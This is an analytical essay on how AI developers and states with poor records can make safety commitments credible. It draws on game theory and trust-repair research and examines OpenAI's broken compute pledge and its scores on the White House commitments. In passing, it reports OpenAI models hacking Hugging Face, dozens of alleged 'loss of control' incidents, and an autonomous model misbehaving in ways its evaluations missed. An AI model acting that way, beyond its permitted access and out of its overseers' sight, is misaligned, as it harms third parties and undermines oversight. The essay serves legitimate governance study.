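# How AI developers and states with poor safety records can make new safety commitments credible

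## What makes a safety commitment credible

A safety commitment is a promise to do, or not to do, something in order to limit harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make many such commitments, such as promising to test a model before release, to stop training if it proves dangerous, or to let outsiders check their work. States make them to one another, often about weapons. A commitment is hardest to judge when the developer or state making it has a poor record. Its record is what observers know of its past promises, conduct, incidents and disclosures.

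According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own AI models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with "employee-like access", in a post reproduced by Zee News in *It can take over the internet* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had made the same pledge earlier that day.

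There were reasons to believe Altman, since he made the promise in public, a competitor had made the same one, and OpenAI had argued for outside assessment well before the break-in, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But the post didn't specify evaluators, dates or scope. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found further incidents, which they said OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. The senator's letter also cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and described their access as "deep", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat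 Embeds Good Evaluators*, both judged that the access fell short of the pledge. In September, before these agreements, an observer could judge the promise only by OpenAI's record and incentives.

A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it when doing so hurts the promiser's interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a weaker definition, under which a commitment is credible if other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. Under that definition, a gullible audience could make any promise credible, so the reasons for the belief matter too.

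Altman's post was close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere, so observers learn little from it. They want to know the promiser's type, the hidden traits that decide how it behaves. Here, that means whether a developer has reformed or is only pretending. A reformed OpenAI would have had every reason to post those sentences in September, but so would an unreformed one with senators writing to it. The post did carry some risk for OpenAI, though, because it gave critics a standard to hold against the company in November.

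### Why a sincere promise can still fail

Even a promise that everyone knows is sincere can fail, because it is made at one time and kept at another. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott worked out this problem for governments in 1977. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Nobel committee's background paper on their prize, gives a version with two periods. In the first period, a government announces its policy for the second, and citizens make decisions based on what they expect it to do. By the second period, no policy can influence those decisions, so the government chooses again and generally finds that a different policy now suits it better. Citizens can foresee this, so they don't believe the announcement.

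One of their examples concerns land in the path of tropical storms. A government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it says that it will not pay for storm protection. Once people have settled, however, protecting them may be the best thing to do. People know this in advance, so they settle there. Economists call this problem time inconsistency because the government's best choice changes over time, even though it has always wanted the best for its citizens and nothing unforeseen has happened.

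A developer's promise to pause has the same structure. Suppose a developer promises in spring to stop training if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. The promise reassures a legislature, which drops its bill, and worried researchers, who stay in their jobs. In autumn the model shows those abilities. The developer has already benefited from its promise, and keeping it would now only set the developer back. The same managers, with the same values, may now sincerely conclude that continuing with extra safeguards is better. Real developers also face surprises that the two-period model leaves out, such as a rival's new release, but Kydland and Prescott argue that a promise can fail without such surprises.

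In their analysis the government ends up with a worse outcome than it could have reached by binding itself, so a sincere promiser has its own reason to want restraints. Schelling (1956) had earlier described how to acquire them in *An Essay on Bargaining*, arguing that a negotiator can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet makes his statement true, because paying $17,000 would gain him $3,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet. This is called tying hands, which means arranging in advance to incur a loss if one breaks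 a promise.

Schelling saw two weaknesses in such devices, and both matter for safety promises. First, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the penalty binds only if the third party is hard to reach or has no interest in making a deal. Second, a promiser can stake its reputation only where other people can see both the promise and the outcome. Anyone could read Altman's pledge, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator inside OpenAI sees what an employee sees.

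### The basic condition

The house buyer illustrates a general rule. Let G be what the promiser gains by breaking the promise, p the chance that someone catches the breach, and L what the promiser then loses. A promiser who weighs only these things keeps the promise when

G < p × L

For the buyer, G is always below $4,000, L is $5,000, and p is practically 1 because the bet is on record, so the condition holds at every price the seller might ask.

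For an AI developer, G is mostly the weeks or months of progress it would lose by running a slow test or halting a training run, along with the associated revenue and investment. The chance p depends on whether outsiders can find and prove a breach while it still matters. L can include fines, lost customers, resignations, tougher laws, and rivals dropping their own restraint in response. A conscientious developer also dislikes breaking its word, which has the same effect as a smaller G. But observers cannot see a developer's conscience, so it is safer for them to check whether the condition holds without it.

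L is easy to overestimate because somebody has to be willing to impose it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two states in which the leading state threatens to restart if the other cheats. In one version, taken from a published scenario, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of disaster, compared with 2.3 percent if both states cooperate through a 36-month pause. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat is not credible, L is close to zero, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research done during the pause has made a race less dangerous. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same logic applies to a regulator whose only penalty would ruin a company that the government relies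 on.

Timing also matters, because a breach usually brings its gain at once and its loss later, and an impatient promiser discounts L. *Conditional Recall* (2025), reviewing the literature on commitment devices, notes that reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players, and that contracts are costly to enforce and never cover every case. An earlier modeling paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), reports more favorable results for voluntary promises. In its simulated technology race, they raised compliance with safety precautions because unsafe players either became identifiable to the others, which supplied some p, or suffered a penalty, which supplied some L.

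### How a race raises the gain from cheating

Competition acts mainly on G. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm developing at maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

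Whether two firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI faster than it can be made safe. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. If the danger is high, the only equilibrium is mutual restraint, or "pacing". In between, both are equilibria, so two firms facing the same risks may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to race then loses more by keeping its own promise than by breaking it.

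Secrecy makes breaking away more tempting. A firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which raises G and delays L. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes breaking away more attractive.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on how the opponent had behaved. These findings are weak evidence about companies because the game was short and stylised, and the researchers had not registered these exploratory analyses in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar pressure in the industry, where one laboratory weakening its safety standards gives the others a market incentive to follow.

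Sources disagree about whether developers can escape this without outside force. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards unless someone external enforces them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a formal example in which minimum safety rules leave two developers better off and their product safer, an outcome they could not sustain by themselves. Rational developers in that position would ask for regulation. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard case, however, firms hold back out of self-interest alone, so outside enforcement is not always necessary. That result requires two firms that can observe each other's progress, and a danger to their own profits large enough to outweigh the prize. The case for outside enforcement is much stronger when rivals are more numerous,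 more secretive, or think the danger is remote.

### What a bad record changes

A company with a good name has something to forfeit. After a scandal it has less, so L shrinks. The record also damages p, because much of what outsiders know about an AI developer comes from the developer. Let s be the chance that a breach comes to light through the company's own reports, and o the chance that outsiders would otherwise find it. Then

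p = s + (1 − s) × o

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. If G is 100, L is 200, s is 0.6 and o is 0.2, then p is 0.68 and the expected loss is 136, so the promise holds. If the company has hidden incidents, observers stop counting on its reports and set s to zero, which lowers p to 0.2. The damage to its reputation also cuts L to 120. The expected loss is then 24, far below the gain of 100. With L at 120, outsiders would have to catch more than 83 percent of breaches themselves to make the promise believable again. If L fell below 100, even perfect detection would not be enough, and the company would have to put up some new stake.

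Detection at that level is difficult to achieve. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

A bad record can also raise L. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company already in court may expect harsher treatment for its next breach than a company with a clean history. It may therefore have less goodwill to lose but face greater legal penalties, so observers need to check which penalties are still in force.

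### Three different doubts

People who say they don't trust a promise may have any of three concerns, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Others may doubt that a developer or state means what it promises. More words will not settle whether it is sincere, since a pretender can say the same things. A costly signal helps, meaning an action that a sincere actor can bear to take but a pretender would find too burdensome.

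Others may believe that a developer or state means its promise today but doubt that it will later. Incentives can change after a promise is made, as Kydland and Prescott showed, and so can the people in charge. A 2023 United States executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that the requirement disappeared when a new president rescinded the order. Companies can change course even more easily, because they can revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes, have no forum before which they must justify their safety decisions. Because proof of present sincerity does not remove this doubt, the promiser has to restrict its own future choices, preferably in a way that its successors cannot undo.

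Or they may doubt that the promiser can do what it says. A developer can sincerely promise to keep its models under control and not know how. OpenAI has described an internal model, built to work autonomously for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. I think this is both a sign of competence, since monitoring caught the problem, and a warning about every promise that rests on such evaluations. Penalties do little to reduce this kind of doubt, because G < p × L assumes the promiser can choose whether to comply. Raising L for a company that cannot comply mostly gives it a reason to hide its failures. Tests that outsiders can repeat and a history of finding problems early address the doubt because they are evidence of skill.

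### Who has to be convinced

The same promise has several audiences, and they need different things from it.

Regulators can compel disclosure and impose penalties, so they need commitments precise enough to enforce and evidence that would stand up in court. OpenAI made commitments to state attorneys general when it restructured, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, complains that much of the information needed to judge its compliance is not public. Confidential documents may satisfy a regulator but leave everyone else unable to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments.

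Staff see much of a company's conduct themselves, and their doubts are more likely to be about what management will do under pressure. They also have leverage. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for the means to slow development. A company that loses its employees' confidence may also lose them to a competitor.

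Rivals need to know what a developer is building before it is released, but this is the information a company least wants to give them. An outside evaluator might be able to confirm what the developer is building without passing on the details. Even then, the companies might not be free to slow down together. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out that it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow a coordinated slowdown, and raises the question of how investors would react. A promise to slow down that convinced a regulator might alarm shareholders, so a company would be tempted to tell each group what it wants to hear.

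Customers care mostly about the products they use, so published incident reports and independent tests of released models may be enough for them. These reports and tests provide little information about the company's unreleased models.

Other states are the hardest to satisfy. They usually cannot sue a foreign developer or demand its files, and they may distrust its government's assurances as much as the company's own, so they need evidence they can gather or check themselves. Governments also differ in how well they can bind themselves at home. Schelling remarked that democracies and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to get themselves tied by public opinion. Where courts, newspapers and voters cannot hold a government to its word, foreign observers have to rely more on inspection and on penalties imposed from abroad.

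## How a bad record changes what observers believe

Observers use an actor's record to guess what it will do next. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behavior. A reputation can therefore exist only where observers are unsure of an actor's characteristics, or type. If everyone were certain that a developer would drop its safety promises as soon as it benefited from doing so, they would learn nothing about the eleventh year from ten years of kept promises.

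### Updating on kept and broken promises

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply to odds, which here are the probability that an actor has reformed divided by the probability that it is only pretending. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reformed actor would behave that way divided by the probability that a pretender would.

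Suppose, for illustration, that a reformed actor keeps 95 percent of its promises and a pretender keeps 60 percent. A kept promise then multiplies the odds that the actor is reformed by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, while a breach divides them by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. The table gives the belief that the actor is reformed after a run of kept promises.

| Promises kept in a row | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
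|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 28% | 86% |
| 2 | 39% | 91% |
| 4 | 61% | 96% |
| 8 | 91% | 99% |

An actor with a bad record must keep eight promises to reach the level of trust that an actor with a good record reaches after two. If it then breaks a promise, observers' belief in it falls from 91 percent to 55 percent, and it must keep five more promises to recover.

The result depends heavily on how often pretenders keep the promise. If a promise is so easy to keep that pretenders keep it 95 percent of the time, as often as reformed actors do, the ratio is 1 and belief does not change. For example, a developer could publish a hundred safety reports on schedule without giving anyone a reason to expect that it would halt a profitable training run. If a promise is so hard to keep that pretenders keep it only 10 percent of the time, while reformed actors still keep it 95 percent of the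 time, keeping it once raises belief from 20 percent to 70 percent.

The calculation also assumes that observers always find out whether the actor kept its word. Suppose they catch only one breach in five and count everything else as a promise kept. A reformed actor then appears to keep 99 percent of its promises and a pretender 92 percent. Eight clean results now raise belief from 20 percent to only 31 percent, and it takes about 50 to reach 91 percent. A detected breach is as damaging as before, because a pretender is still eight times as likely as a reformed actor to be caught in one. Poor monitoring therefore also hurts a reformed actor, which has no quick way to show that it has changed.

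### Why a pretender may behave well for years

The pretender in this example keeps a fixed share of its promises, but a real one would choose when to keep them. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) works out how it would make that choice, using a model of a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals. Each rival decides in turn whether to enter the store's market. If one enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money.

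The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that the threat of a price war should fail in this situation. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, because no others remain to deter. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the store has no reason to fight the second-to-last one either. The same argument applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

In Kreps and Wilson's version of the story, rivals think there is a slight chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from price wars. A "weak" store, which loses money by fighting, then has a reason to imitate a strong one, since giving way once would show that it is weak and bring in every later rival. When n rivals remain, a rival stays out if it believes that the chance of a strong store is greater than bⁿ, where b is its profit from entering peacefully, a number between 0 and 1. If it enters and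 faces a price war, it loses 1 − b. Because bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, even a small chance of a strong store can deter rivals when many remain. In their example, where b is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out as long as more than ten remain.

They also consider a case in which rivals start with a 10 percent belief that the store is strong. While more than four rivals remain, a store of either type would fight, so rivals would learn nothing from a price war and their belief would stay at 10 percent. With three left, a weak store fights only a third of the time, and the rival risks entering the market. If the store fights, belief rises to 25 percent. If it gives way, belief drops to zero and stays there. A weak store never fights the last rival.

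Keeping a safety promise corresponds to fighting in the chain-store model, and an unreformed actor that pretends to have reformed corresponds to the weak store. While the pretender has a long future to protect, it behaves exactly like a reformed actor, so early good conduct is poor evidence of reform. Conduct becomes informative only when the future value of a good reputation no longer clearly exceeds what the actor would gain by breaking its promise.

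A party with a good record can still break a commitment because one breach offers an unusually large gain or because little future remains. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more to a firm, and that the firm will pay more to acquire it, the more often it expects to use it. A developer that thinks its next model will decide who wins the market expects little later use for a good reputation. Its record from years when less was at stake may be a poor guide to how it will act then, even if the record is accurate.

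### How trust can return

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a store that gives way once never regains its reputation, because its type is fixed and only a weak store gives way. But governments lose elections and companies replace their managers, so their types can change. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models a government whose type can change. Households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either taxes them at the expected rate or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always taxes at the expected rate, while an opportunistic one chooses whichever benefits it more. In each period, there is a small chance that one type replaces the other without households noticing.

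After a confiscation, households know the government was opportunistic, but a trustworthy one may since have replaced it. Suppose each type of government has a 5 percent chance per period of being replaced by the other, and households produce at full capacity once they are at least 50 percent sure the government is trustworthy. In Phelan's equations, their belief that it is trustworthy then starts at 5 percent and rises to 14, 30 and 59 percent after one, two and three periods of good behavior. While this belief is rising, an opportunistic government randomizes between confiscating and holding back to improve its reputation.

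Once belief passes 50 percent, an opportunistic government is certain to confiscate, because there is now a full harvest to take. A government that still holds back must therefore be trustworthy, and belief jumps to 95 percent, the highest it can go given that a government's type may change. In this model, a government's behavior is most revealing just after trust has returned, so observers who relax their checks at the first signs of recovery would be checking less when they could learn the most. Phelan's model also reproduces his finding that real governments that have recently betrayed trust are more likely than others to do so again.

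A long good record can also hide a decline. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove that when observers see only noisy signals of an actor's conduct, the actor cannot forever keep a reputation for behavior that goes against its own interests. Suppose an ambiguous sign of trouble is twice as likely to come from an actor that is only pretending to be committed to safety as from one that is committed. Observers who were 50 percent sure of the actor's commitment become 33 percent sure, while those who were 99 percent sure remain 98 percent sure. An actor with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing from one small lapse, and still has a reason to do it again. Cripps and colleagues show that these lapses eventually add up and observers learn the truth, but this may take a very long time.

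With perfect monitoring, by contrast, a single lapse can expose the actor, so a reputation can last. When monitoring is imperfect, they conclude, a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing observers' doubts about the actor's type, such as the possibility in Phelan's model that this type changes. Some lasting doubt is useful because it gives a well-regarded actor a reason to keep behaving well.

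New leadership can change an organization, but its record may reflect the decisions of people who no longer run it. In *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999), a firm's only asset is its name, and customers cannot see when the name changes hands. Firms buy and sell names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), names still gain value after successes and lose it after failures, so they carry some information. An AI developer can keep its name while the people who earned its reputation leave, which has much the same effect as a hidden sale. New managers may also inherit suspicion that their predecessors earned. In both cases, observers need to know who now makes the decisions.

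The discussion so far has treated an actor's type as fixed. In *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), a firm builds quality through investment and loses it through neglect. Customers can't directly see the investment or the quality, and the firm's reputation is their belief that its quality is high. Whether a firm with a bad reputation tries to improve depends on what kind of news reaches customers.

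Suppose customers learn about a firm only from good news, such as a successful drug trial that proves its quality. A firm with a poor reputation invests because it gains most from a success, while a firm with an excellent reputation has less to gain and stops investing. If customers learn only from bad news, such as exploding batteries, the incentives reverse. A firm with a good reputation invests to protect it, but one with a bad reputation has little left to protect and stops investing. Customers expect this, so the firm's reputation does not recover and it has no reason to try. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to research on eBay, where sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

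Safety looks much more like the bad-news case. An accident proves that something was wrong, but a year without one is weak evidence of safety, especially if nobody outside the company could have seen an accident. In this model, a developer with a bad record might rationally decide that better safety work is a waste of money. But when investment is cheap enough, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find an equilibrium in which firms with low reputations do invest, and it becomes essentially the only equilibrium if observers also receive good news or a continuous stream of information. Outsiders who want an offender to reform therefore have a practical reason to give it a reliable way to show improvement.

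### What experiments on broken trust have found

Psychologists have studied how people revise their trust, which may differ from what Bayes' rule recommends. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner. The partner behaved equally badly in two conditions but deceived participants in only one.

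Participants whose partner had behaved badly but had not deceived them came to trust the partner again after a consistent series of trustworthy acts. Participants whom the partner had also deceived never fully regained trust, even after a promise, an apology and the same series of trustworthy acts. A promise to change sped up recovery, which suggests that people give such promises some weight, but it helped less after deception.

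One possible explanation is that deception changes how people interpret later good conduct. Someone who has met a skilled liar may expect a pretender to keep 90 percent of the promises that others can see, rather than 60 percent. In the earlier example, raising belief from 20 to 91 percent would then take 68 kept promises instead of eight. If this explanation is right, it isn't irrational to stay suspicious after deception, and a company that hid an incident would find it harder to regain trust than one that had the same incident and reported it.

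Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, compared apology with denial in two studies. Participants judged a candidate for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. Some participants learned that the candidate had allegedly not known the rules, a failure of competence, and others that the candidate had allegedly misreported on purpose, a failure of integrity. The candidate then either apologized or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial restored more when it concerned integrity.

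By apologizing, a speaker admits guilt and signals an intention to do better. After a mistake, that intention can outweigh the guilt, because capable people make mistakes and learn from them. Dishonesty is harder to excuse. In Washington University in St. Louis' news item *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any later show of repentance. OpenAI's loss of control of a model in the Hugging Face break-in was primarily a failure of competence. Knowing about other incidents and keeping quiet, as outside researchers allege that OpenAI did, would be a failure of integrity, and an apology for the break-in would do little to repair it.

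When evidence of guilt emerged later, however, an earlier apology restored more trust than an earlier denial. A guilty company therefore has reason to choose denial only if it expects the evidence to stay hidden, which gives outsiders another reason to uncover it. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that declining to comment had the weaknesses of both apology and denial, since it neither disputed guilt nor offered any sign of reform.

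Organizations can back up their words with actions. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring Trustworthiness after Adverse Events*, studied "hostage posting," in which an organization accepts monitoring and penalties for future misconduct. People trusted an organization more if it had volunteered for these measures, but it gained little or no trust if someone else had imposed them. Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, compared penance, in which offenders accept a cost for what they did, with regulation, in which they accept limits on what they can do next. Both could restore trust, largely by persuading people that the offender had repented.

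These findings concern what a measure reveals about the actor, which is only part of its value. An imposed monitor is poor evidence of a company's sincerity, since an insincere company would have to accept it too. It can still make the company's promise worth relying on by raising the chance of catching a breach, even if nobody thinks better of the company. Conversely, a company may win trust by volunteering for a monitor that is too weak to find anything.

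### How far the experiments apply to companies

The experiments measure how much people trust an offender, but they cannot show whether the offender deserves it. A denial restored trust in the job candidate because it was persuasive. A technique that restores trust without changing behavior is dangerous for anyone deciding whether to rely on a safety promise.

Most of these studies also have volunteers judge a stranger over a short period, with little at stake. A company has many employees, who may disagree about what went wrong, and its apology comes from executives and lawyers with a court case in mind. Regulators can demand documents and wait years for results. The direction of the finding about deception probably applies to companies too, because it fits the logic of updating, but a brief money game can't show how many years of good conduct a company would need to regain trust.

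There is less evidence from organizations, and it is less consistent. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared how six responses to failures of competence and integrity affected customers' satisfaction, loyalty and view of the organization's trustworthiness. Apology and denial worked best. This broadly agrees with the laboratory work, but customers are only one audience for a safety promise, and usually not the best informed. Other research on customers whom a company had let down found that an apology worked better than a promise to change after a failure of integrity, while a promise worked better after a failure of competence. Because how effective an apology seems depends on what it is compared with, it would be unwise to base rules for companies on the laboratory results alone.

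In several experiments, people accepted apologies for incompetence more readily than apologies for dishonesty, but the same group of researchers did much of this work. Independent replications with organizations as the offenders would be more informative than further studies of job candidates.

### Whether records matter between states

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether governments use one another's records. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that in a crisis leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. He examined how leaders discussed their opponents in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over the missiles in Cuba. His most striking case is Berlin, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines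 for the Western powers to leave the city and let them pass. Western leaders still took his threats more seriously as Soviet military power grew.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, analyzed statistical data on military disputes and reached the opposite conclusion. Countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also argue that crises are a misleading place to look for the effects of reputation, because opponents may never challenge a country known for standing firm. Even when leaders speak only of another state's interests, their view of those interests may rest on how that state behaved in the past.

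This criticism weakens Press's conclusion more than his evidence. He may well be right that leaders in a crisis talk mostly about military power, but past conduct may already have shaped which crises occur. The statistical evidence is also open to question, because a country that backs down may be weak in ways the data miss, and that weakness, rather than the backing down itself, could invite the later challenge. Both works also concern resolve, meaning the willingness to carry out a threat. A state that backs down in confrontations can still keep its agreements, so neither result applies directly to promises of restraint.

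Government borrowing is a closer comparison because a loan depends on a promise to repay. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Michael Tomz (2007) studied lending to governments over three centuries. Lenders charged unfamiliar borrowers more and offered better terms as they built up a record of payment. Governments that defaulted could regain access to credit, typically after settling with their unpaid creditors. Because default hurt a government's access to credit but not permanently, this history fits Phelan's model, in which a government's type can change, better than the chain-store model, in which a lost reputation can't be recovered.

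Tomz also found that lenders took circumstances into account. Defaulting during a severe depression hurt a government's reputation less than defaulting in prosperous times, and repaying during a depression helped it more. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose that in a depression reliable borrowers repay 60 percent of the time and unreliable ones 20 percent. A default then only halves the odds that a borrower is reliable, because reliable borrowers often default too, while repayment triples them. A developer that delays a release for safety testing while a rival is overtaking it gives observers similar evidence. One such delay may be stronger evidence of reliability than several years of promises kept while the developer was comfortably ahead.

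## How AI developers have kept and broken their safety promises

Frontier developers have published detailed safety promises only since about 2023, so their record is short. They have kept some of these promises, failed to keep others, and rewritten a few before they took effect. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024, so researchers can compare 16 companies on similar promises.

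### Scores on the White House commitments

The eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House include testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting on their limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the White House text. They then searched documents each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what each indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague phrases such as "protecting children."

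| Indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Wang and colleagues report that the 16 companies scored 52 percent on average. Companies did worst at securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. (The body of the paper gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.) They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies make no models that generate either and got those points largely by default.

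Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government body, the US AI Safety Institute, test their models directly, and only Google and Inflection had published evidence that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

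Scoring companies by what they disclose can also overstate or understate their compliance. A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, sometimes for good security reasons, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no proof of compliance, not that they found a breach.

On the other hand, the study used only the companies' own documents and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. It also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. OpenAI came first, even though the study ran to the end of 2024 and journalists had reported that May that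 the company had not kept its best-known safety pledge.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made that pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power. Researchers need it for experiments, and a developer could otherwise use it to build and run products.

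Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team promised this computing power never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep elevating its safety work.

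In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*). The magazine also reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes a further claim that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work.

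In a letter to senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It added that it had always intended the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote in it that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI also tied the computing resources to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety research in general.

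The wording of the promise makes a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. The company might have meant to provide 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Since the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI could argue that it still has time. The New Yorker's estimate is also a share of OpenAI's total compute, while the promise concerned the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But OpenAI disbanded the team without giving it the resources the announcement had led it to expect.

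OpenAI had already benefited from the promise by then. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". The benefit came before OpenAI had to provide the compute, as in the problem Kydland and Prescott described. If OpenAI had promised the team a stated share of compute each quarter and published how much the team received, outsiders would have seen the shortfall within months.

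Former employees could have drawn attention to it sooner, but speaking out might have cost them money. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that allowed it to take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. The earlier silence of former staff therefore may not be evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

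### What Anthropic kept and what it rewrote

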